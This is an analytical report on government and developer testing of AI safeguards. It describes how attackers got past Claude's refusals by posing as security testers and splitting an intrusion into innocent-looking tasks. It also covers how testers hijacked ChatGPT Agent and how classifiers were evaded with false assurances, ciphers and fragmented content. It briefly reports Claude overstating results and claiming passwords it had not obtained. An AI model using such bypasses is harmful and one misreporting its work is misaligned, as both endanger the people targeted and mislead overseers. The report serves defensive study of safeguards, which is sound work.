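In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

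The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Their software also split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate by itself, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it.

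Someone who read only one of these exchanges might have seen nothing wrong. The records as a whole looked much more suspicious, because the activity went on for a long time and peaked at several operations per second. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, staff mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company then improved its classifiers for detecting hacking.

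A government tester could have discovered in advance that splitting an attack into innocent-looking tasks gets past Claude's refusals, but not that a particular group was using this method against 30 organisations that month. The records also showed how useful Claude was to real attackers, which is difficult to measure in a laboratory. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

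However, the detection came too late for some of the victims, and Anthropic does not say how long the campaign had run. The company could see only what the group did with Claude, so it would have missed any use of other developers' models. One detected campaign is also little evidence of how many a developer misses. Anthropic now catches more than a few campaigns. A Fraunhofer index of malware research tags the company's September 2026 misuse report with 37 labels of the kind Anthropic gives to the groups behind them.

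### Why developers miss things in their own records

Rao and colleagues collected problems with monitoring from three CAISI workshops in 2025 and from 87 papers. Their report lists what practitioners and researchers find difficult, so it does not show how common each problem is. But it helps explain how a developer can hold evidence of a flaw without knowing it.

Logs do not show what a user intends. Anthropic studies how people use Claude with a tool called Clio, whose creators acknowledge that it cannot definitively determine the purpose of a request. A request to scan a network can look the same whether it comes from the network's owner or from a spy. Participants in the workshops also thought companies should make more use of the telemetry they already have.

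The relevant records may also be spread across several places. A customer's request might pass through an app made by one company, a model made by another and a computer owned by a third, and each company sees only part of what happens. Even within one company, engineers struggle to combine logs from distributed systems. If a business builds a product on someone else's model, the model's developer may not know what the product is for. When an open-weight model runs on a customer's own machines, the developer may have no data on how it is used, and so loses much of its advantage over a government.

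Monitors are also hard to check. Measuring how many harmful conversations a monitor misses requires labels showing which conversations were harmful, and Rao and colleagues found that such labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. Human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of conversations on a large service, and some models may behave differently when they detect monitoring.

When a company finds a flaw, others may not hear about it. Workshop participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability. They also saw few incentives to report incidents, and noted that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A government may therefore learn of a flaw only if the developer recognises it, considers it important and decides to pass it on.

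### Three levels of access

What the developer agrees to share largely determines how much of the gap an evaluator can close. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, according to what testers can do with the model, what they learn about it and how long they have. The researchers wanted to give a concrete meaning to "appropriate" access, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, but testers of safeguards need much of the same access.

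| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, and classifiers that testers can switch off | The model's standing instructions, training topics, basic statements about internal results, the design of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether the system has obvious flaws |
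| AL2 | Grey-box, adding fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Adds the settings of the deployed system and a detailed account of how the company tested it | At least 20 business days | How well the safeguards withstand targeted attacks, and more reliably what the model can do |
| AL3 | White-box, adding the model's internal activity and the classifiers themselves | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and the thresholds for blocking | More than 20 business days | Whether the model has hidden abilities or behaviours, and whether the company's reported results hold up |

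A tester who finds nothing at AL1 has learned fairly little. At AL2, fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model does not show in ordinary use. At AL3, testers can also check the model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. But AL3 is the most speculative level. The evidence for white-box methods comes from models with published parameters, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model.

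In practice, testers often get much less than 20 days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had a week at most with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues point out that extensive documentation has limited use for testers who have no time to read it. But a list of known flaws might take only an hour to read, so a short deadline is a poor reason to withhold it.

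### What evaluators actually receive

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes the access that outside evaluators had as of January 2026. Companies usually negotiate access in confidential contracts, so the researchers relied partly on their own experience. Several work for evaluation organisations and have an interest in better access, but they are also among the few people who have seen the arrangements first-hand.

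Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and few got it more than two or three weeks before a model's launch. They rarely or never received training data, access to the model's internals or even basic documents about how the company trained and deployed it. Some saw the model's written reasoning, but often only in fixed examples instead of for each prompt they wrote.

CAISI, UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research had deeper access than most evaluators, but even the best arrangements known to Brundage and colleagues fell well short of AL3. Evaluators tested through the developer's ordinary type of interface, with access to a helpful-only model and the model's reasoning. They also received a few non-public documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. All of this depended on the developer's goodwill, and an evaluator that needs an invitation to test the next model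 may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings about the current one.

The access evaluators do get can be unreliable. Developers sometimes update a model during a test, limit testers to very few requests, or, when their servers are busy, switch to a weaker version without telling anyone. If a jailbreak works on Monday and fails on Thursday, the tester may not know whether the developer has fixed the flaw, changed the model or introduced a bug. Developers also often refuse to promise not to train on an evaluator's test questions, and such training could make the same test useless for the next model.

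### Why developers withhold information

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Competitors could copy their methods for selecting training data, and even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. However, Bengio and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Protecting trade secrets is also a much weaker reason to withhold a list of past jailbreaks than to withhold details of how a model was built.

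User privacy is a better argument, especially for telemetry. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and few would expect a government agency to read the conversations. Rao and colleagues cite legal limits on sharing personal data without consent, as well as companies' promises to business customers. Even with names removed, the time and details of a conversation can identify someone. But an evaluator often needs only a count, such as how many conversations in a month contained a certain attack. Williams and colleagues published aggregate rates without releasing the conversations, and a developer could produce similar figures at a government's request.

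Finally, sensitive information can leak. A helpful-only model or a report on a classifier's weaknesses would be valuable to a criminal. Evaluators who work with several developers might carry secrets from one to another, even by accident. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a release.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, give testers temporary accounts, record what they do, and let them read the most sensitive documents only on site. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already open confidential records to financial auditors and let hired hackers attack their networks. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is achievable and unlikely to create significant security risks, but they do not quantify those risks. A leaked set of working jailbreaks could do harm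 before the developer had fixed them all. Still, a developer that has already given government testers its classifier scores would struggle to argue that it cannot share them.

### Testing without seeing the secrets

Secure enclaves may ease some of these trade-offs. An enclave is a protected area of a computer where a program can process data without exposing it to the people who run the machine. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), a project of Anthropic, UK AISI and the non-profit OpenMined, explored this approach for AI testing. It can protect both sides, since the evaluator does not get a copy of the model and the developer does not get the test questions.

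OpenMined also develops PySyft, software that lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains. An evaluator could in principle use PySyft to send a developer a program that searches the developer's logs for a new kind of attack and returns only the number of matches. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an early use of PySyft on a commercial model.

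In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop ways of testing AI when the model, the data or the test itself has to stay confidential. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and best practices (*Announcement*, 2026). The agreement does not give CAISI access to any developer's logs. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that tools for confidential testing need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for very large computations.

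Keeping the data secret also does not prove that it is complete. A developer could leave the worst conversations out of the logs it makes available, by mistake or on purpose, and an evaluator who sees only totals would have trouble noticing. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

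## What do governments know that developers do not?

Governments have secret information that is relevant to AI testing. Their weapons laboratories know which information would help someone build a bomb, and their intelligence agencies know how hostile states operate. A government that tests several companies' models can also compare them, even though the developers keep many of their results from one another.

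### Classified knowledge

Someone testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon has to recognise a dangerous answer. A physicist without a security clearance can check the answer against textbooks, but a weapons designer can also tell whether it solves a problem that has held up real weapons programmes. In the US, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes most information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. A developer can get security clearances for a few employees, but those employees could not copy what they learned into a test that runs on the company's ordinary servers.

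A developer working alone therefore has to base its tests on published material. It may overlook an answer that looks like routine engineering but fills an important gap, or block one that sounds alarming but can be found in an encyclopaedia.

Intelligence about hostile states could help governments test AI systems for misuse in hacking. An agency that has followed a group for years may know which tools it uses and how it hides its work, so a red team could imitate the group instead of guessing. During the espionage campaign of September 2025, Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, while an intelligence agency might have seen what the same group did to its victims. Governments have published very little about how often such intelligence leads testers to a flaw, so this advantage is plausible but unproven.

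Classified knowledge mostly helps testers judge the information a model reveals. It helps much less with getting past the safeguards, because testers don't need state secrets to disguise a request so that it fools a classifier.

### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented use of classified knowledge in AI testing is a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The two began working together in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), they were also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top-secret settings, so Anthropic had a possible customer as well as a testing partner.

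According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It classified the list at a level that Anthropic's staff could see, and they used it to build a classifier that monitors conversations in real time.

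Testing the classifier was harder because Anthropic did not want to share users' conversations and the NNSA could not share its secrets, so they used artificial conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, from which Anthropic generated more than 300 others, a figure reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

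The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts concerned weapons (3.8 ÷ 5.2). A set of 300 would therefore contain about 219 prompts about weapons and only 81 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the 219. Even with no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag 3,600 of every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

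The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. Anthropic cleared these with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed they were about current events. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but they were using deliberately concerning prompts. Someone who really wanted weapons information would try to sound harmless, and the published detection rate comes from what Anthropic calls clear examples.

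When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build their own with the NNSA. *Genesis Mission partnership*, Anthropic's post about a later project with the Energy Department, lists the classifier among the two organizations' past work. Anthropic does not appear to have published error rates since the first ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier still works well with newer models and against newer attacks.

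The method probably matters more than the figures. A government can use what it knows to write indicators and check labels without revealing the secrets behind them, but the developer then has to trust the labels. If the NNSA marks a prompt as dangerous, it may be unable to explain why, and without the reason, an engineer will find it harder to anticipate other versions of the request.

### The TRAINS taskforce

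This kind of expertise is spread across many parts of the US government. In November 2024 CAISI set up a taskforce to bring it together, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members. The Defense Department took part through its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. The Energy Department took part through ten national laboratories, and Homeland Security through CISA. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, also joined.

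CAISI chairs the group. Members jointly develop tests and conduct red teaming on subjects ranging from nuclear and biological weapons to critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

According to NIST, CAISI's mission covers only unclassified evaluations, so it needs these partners. CAISI has expertise in AI testing and relationships with developers, while the Energy Department and the NSA have the classified knowledge. A single taskforce also means developers do not have to negotiate with each agency separately.

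In May 2026 the government announced that TRAINS would assess models before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply versions with few or no safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2024. At the time TRAINS had not disclosed which tests it would use, so outsiders had little basis for judging how much the agencies' knowledge added.

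### A view across companies

Those agreements give the US government access to unreleased models from five competing companies. A developer can buy its rivals' products and attack them as any customer could, but it usually cannot switch off their safeguards, as CAISI sometimes can. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the classifiers and other outer safeguards off. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points on a test of turning known browser bugs into working attacks, and GPT-5.5 earned 41%. The two scored roughly the same on a set of hacking puzzles.

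A government can use comparisons like this to learn which abilities are spreading and which are limited to one company. Comparisons could also help it find flaws. If testers find that a disguise gets past one company's classifier, they can try it on the other four the same week. Confidentiality agreements may prevent them from telling the other companies where the idea came from, but they can still report that it works.

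An independent evaluator can also correct developers' claims about their own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published results suggesting that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it was closer in capability to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used some unpublished tests, which a developer cannot train for, and had fixed its set of tests before seeing the results.

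### Testing Chinese models without permission

V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so CAISI could download it and run it on its own servers without asking DeepSeek. CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models this way, beginning in September 2025 with three earlier DeepSeek models. It compared those three with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

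CAISI's hijacking tests count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's task. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

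The rates behind this ratio were far apart, so it does not exaggerate a small difference. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one set of tests, DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

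GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, using emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI's automated red teaming, which searches for attacks suited to a particular model, eventually succeeded. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not for as long as the American closed models.

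GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. A test that used only the first kind of request would have made its safeguards against misuse look strong. CAISI also points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so these results show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

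CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before its parameters were due to be published. Without the parameters, they ran only a limited set of hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, which it completed in one of ten attempts.

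UK AISI has also measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed models in hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Because people can run open-weight models unmonitored, governments can use the gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare.

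Universities and rival companies can also download open-weight models, so access to them is not unique to governments. CAISI's additional advantages are its unpublished tests and its access to American models with safeguards off. CAISI ran Z.ai's model from its parameters and did not test the company's online service, which may have further safeguards. It warns that results there could differ.

### A tester with interests of its own

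The US government also wants American companies to beat Chinese ones. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the tests, and CAISI's mission includes ensuring American dominance of international AI standards.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation a political "hit piece". He develops open-weight models himself, including some that do not refuse requests, so he has an interest in the argument too. He points out that CAISI presented no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors, that outsiders cannot repeat its private tests, and that downloading DeepSeek's model does not send any data to China. He is wrong that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, since it included gpt-oss, but a comparison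 with several would have better shown whether the weakness was specific to DeepSeek.

CAISI has since published results that do not suit a campaign against Chinese AI. It reported that GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack. In 2025 it had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best, but it later found that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. These results make it hard to believe that CAISI simply invents or suppresses findings when told to.

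Bias could still affect what CAISI tests and how. In its security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American closed models with all the safeguards their customers get, but ran GLM-5.2 without any that Z.ai might add. This comparison is fair for a business planning to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but less so for a customer of Z.ai. The choice of subjects is also one-sided. The models named in NIST's list of evaluations from 2025 and 2026 are all Chinese, while American models appear in the reports for comparison. Readers can therefore learn a lot from these reports about flaws in DeepSeek's models, but not what CAISI found in OpenAI's.

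### Flaws that governments keep

Security agencies have a more direct conflict of interest, because a flaw that endangers the public may also help them spy. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a company about a flaw or keep it secret. Under the current charter, which the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds a flaw nobody has made public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Representatives of the intelligence agencies, the FBI, the Commerce Department and others then weigh how serious the flaw is and who it could harm against its value for intelligence or police work.

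If government reviewers vote to disclose a flaw, the government tells the company within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). If they keep it secret, they have to reconsider after a year. Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and formerly head of the NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him on the need to use them against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise escape notice.

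The case against him is EternalBlue, a program the NSA wrote to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained NSA hacking tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. In May, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their computers until they paid. The Washington Times (2017) reports that the attack reached more than 150 countries and briefly disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Many of the victims had not installed the fix, and they would have had years longer to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

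In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw it had found in the way Windows checks digital certificates, instead of keeping it secret. The flaw could have let an attacker pass off malware as software from a trusted company. Microsoft released a fix and publicly credited the NSA. Its customers benefited from the agency's skill without first becoming the agency's potential targets. But one disclosure is little evidence of how many other flaws the agency was keeping at the time. The process for deciding which flaws to disclose is also only a policy. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) pointed out that any president could change it "with the stroke of a pen".

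### Do these rules cover AI?

No published American rule on government disclosure appears to specifically name flaws in AI systems. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* applies to vulnerabilities in "information systems and technologies". That includes a bug in the software around a chatbot, and could include a jailbreak or a prompt injection. But the policy predates modern chatbots, and it is unclear whether agencies submit such flaws.

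The process also fits AI flaws badly because it assumes that a company can fix a flaw once it knows about it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that fixes for machine-learning systems often solve only part of the problem, and may be expensive or make the system work less well. Many companies are also not ready to receive reports. Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 companies that sell AI had no disclosure policy. Jailbreaks were among the flaws that the other companies' policies most often excluded.

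An intelligence agency could nevertheless have reasons to keep an AI flaw secret. If a foreign official uses an AI assistant to manage email, a prompt injection that hijacks the assistant could give the agency access to the official's mailbox. The same injection would also work against the assistant's other users, including Americans, which creates the same dilemma as EternalBlue. The case for secrecy is somewhat stronger with an open-weight model, because telling the developer does not fix copies people have already downloaded, though the government could still warn the people using them.

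A company that shows CAISI the weak points of its classifiers has to trust the testers to report every flaw they find, and this affects how much developers will share. CAISI sits on TRAINS alongside the NSA, which also has a role in AI security under an executive order of June 2026. A published rule requiring government evaluators to report all such flaws to the developer would make it easier for developers to trust them.

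Britain has a similar overlap. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. GCHQ has its own process for deciding which software flaws to keep secret. In September 2025, AISI and the centre published work on how far the usual methods of reporting software flaws could apply to AI safeguards.

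## What have government testers found that developers had missed?

Government testers have found serious flaws in systems that the developers had already tested, and the developers have confirmed several of them. Most of the public detail comes from two posts of 12 September 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic described about a year of work with CAISI and UK AISI. The institutes' statements contain much less. AISI thanked the companies for access and referred readers to their posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also left it to the companies to describe the findings.

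### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It could operate a computer and use websites where its user had logged in, so a flaw in such a product can expose much more than a conversation.

CAISI found two vulnerabilities that OpenAI describes as novel. OpenAI had given CAISI early access, which helped the team learn how the system worked before it attacked the released version. Both vulnerabilities were conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. CAISI bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

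The full attack worked about half the time, so an attacker who could make four independent attempts would succeed at least once about 94% of the time.

OpenAI has not published the details, but it is clear in general why the attack took two kinds of skill. A security engineer might reasonably give low priority to a conventional flaw that only software inside the system can reach, because an outsider cannot send it the right input. But an agent works inside the system and also reads text written by strangers. If hidden instructions in that text take over the agent, it can send the input for the attacker. A specialist in hijacking agents might have made the agent misbehave, but without the software flaws, the product's design would have limited the damage.

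The attack also had to get past AI-based protections, which requires a sense of how models respond to different wordings. CAISI's team had expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agent security, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. A company that has separate teams test cybersecurity and agent security could easily miss a combination like this, though OpenAI has not said how it organised its own tests.

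According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that mistake to OpenAI's engineers, which would mean the company knew about the flaws and underrated them. But CyberScoop was summarising OpenAI's post, so the post is the better source. CAISI's testers seem to have come close to dismissing their own discovery.

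This is the strongest published case of a government finding something a developer had missed. OpenAI had already tested the product and released it to customers when CAISI reported the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, so the hard part had been finding them.

### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards for universal jailbreaks in May 2025, before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and continued through both. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let them read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off some protections, including account bans, so that they could attack one part of the system at a time.

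The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI also built special versions of the system to follow up on particular results. Repeating the attacks let the testers check whether a repair had worked. A single test before launch would have left no time for this.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in policy enforcement, and others to further training of the classifiers. The testers found several universal jailbreaks against the monitors, by hand and with automated attacks, and OpenAI used these jailbreaks to measure whether the monitors were improving.

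Other reports concerned how OpenAI had set up the product. Harmful material could enter or leave through certain routes without triggering moderation. A better classifier could not fix this, because the material never reached it. UK AISI found these gaps by testing the product from end to end, and OpenAI considered this testing especially useful.

According to VentureBeat's report on OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, UK AISI found seven universal exploits in four rounds of testing. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded the company's risk thresholds. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one universal exploit can unlock many requests. UK AISI also had inside information that ordinary attackers would lack.

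By the end of the summer, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal attacks on the full system were still possible, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. OpenAI argues that its monitoring would therefore probably catch a real attacker, who would eventually lose their account.

That is plausible for someone who does all their experimenting on one account, but it depends on how quickly OpenAI acts on the flags and how easily a banned user can come back. UK AISI tested with bans switched off, so it measured neither. OpenAI's post does not mention a separate test of ban evasion like the one Clymer and colleagues propose.

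### Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, its system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. They attacked several versions before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in general terms the weaknesses they found.

Some attacks misled the classifier through the text it read. In early versions, adding a false assurance to a conversation could stop the classifier from detecting anything wrong. Other attacks hid harmful content with ciphers or substituted characters, or broke it into pieces that looked harmless in a longer text. The testers also built an automated system that gradually improved a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its safeguards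 when it published the post. UK AISI has since made automated attacks a research subject of their own. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique from February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses one at a time, but it restructured its safeguards after one jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a way that its standard detection methods missed. The company could have trained its classifiers to recognise that encoding, but an attacker might then have invented another. The new design is meant to deal with the whole class of attacks, though Anthropic did not explain what it had changed.

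This finding probably matters more than several of the others combined, because a successful redesign also stops related attacks that nobody has thought of yet, while a patch stops only a known attack. The need for a redesign also suggests that the weakness came from an assumption in the original design, so outsiders should have an advantage in finding this kind of flaw.

Anthropic gave the testers details of how its safeguards worked, classifier scores and a list of vulnerabilities it already knew about. But it did not publish how many weaknesses they found, which institute found each one, or how many affected only early versions that no customer had used. UK AISI counts "dozens of vulnerabilities" from its biosecurity work with Anthropic and OpenAI combined. That fits OpenAI's figure of more than a dozen reports, since UK AISI's total also covers Anthropic and one report can describe several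 vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also compared this work with its public bug bounties. It said bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams are better at subtle attacks that require deep knowledge of the system. It also said long collaborations uncover more complex flaws than single evaluations do. At critical times, it was in contact with the institutes every day.

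### How long a jailbreak takes

UK AISI has tested many systems besides these. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken models gave prohibited information almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. In May 2026, The Star reported the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini.

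A pass or fail mark cannot show which systems are better protected if they all fail, so UK AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a working attack. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of its red team, compares two kinds of misuse of the same model.

| System and type of misuse | Expert time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AISI |
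| Another leading system, released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | UK AISI |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in spring 2026, hacking | About 6 hours | The Star |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is a real improvement, and a novice would need much longer than UK AISI's experts. However, the comparison covers only two systems, and UK AISI does not name them, so they may come from different companies.

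The ten-minute attack is weaker evidence of what governments add, because it used a vulnerability that was already public. Any competent in-house team could have tried it, so the developer had either not looked for it or not finished fixing it. For the other system, the testers had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which is better evidence that they found something the developer could not have looked up.

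UK AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defences. Companies have concentrated on biological misuse, where they can block more requests without annoying many legitimate users. More capable models are not necessarily safer. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

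An evaluator trying only to find as many flaws as possible would therefore avoid biology and look at subjects the developer had neglected. UK AISI has spent much of its time on biology, one of the best-defended subjects, because the possible harm is so great. Its success there is more impressive as a result, but its findings are a poor guide to where most flaws are.

These times also measure only how long it takes to make a model comply, not whether the answers were correct or a novice could have used them.

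### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The closest thing to a direct comparison of developer and government testing involves GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in summer 2026. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the chips that run AI models, so a single chip would have needed about 80 years.

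OpenAI tested the jailbreaks it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take a model hundreds of steps. With the safeguards off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks using the best jailbreak and 83.6% without one, so the jailbreak did not make it noticeably less capable. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10% of the tasks, and after OpenAI made repairs, it completed none.

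UK AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. They also appeared to preserve its abilities on public hacking tests. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

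This suggests that a small team of experts can find attacks that a very large automated search misses. But GPU-hours cannot be converted into hours of human work, and OpenAI did not rely only on automation. Four private red-teaming organisations had also tested the model for more than a month, starting on 3 June. Like UK AISI, they could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' decisions. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything these organisations found, but it did not publish how many universal jailbreaks that included, so it is impossible to tell whether UK AISI found attacks that they had missed.

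OpenAI also already knew that its defences against hacking were weaker than its defences in biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the hacking ones. UK AISI's results were consistent with this weakness. The institute added a set of working attacks that OpenAI could reproduce, so that it could fix the flaws they exploited.

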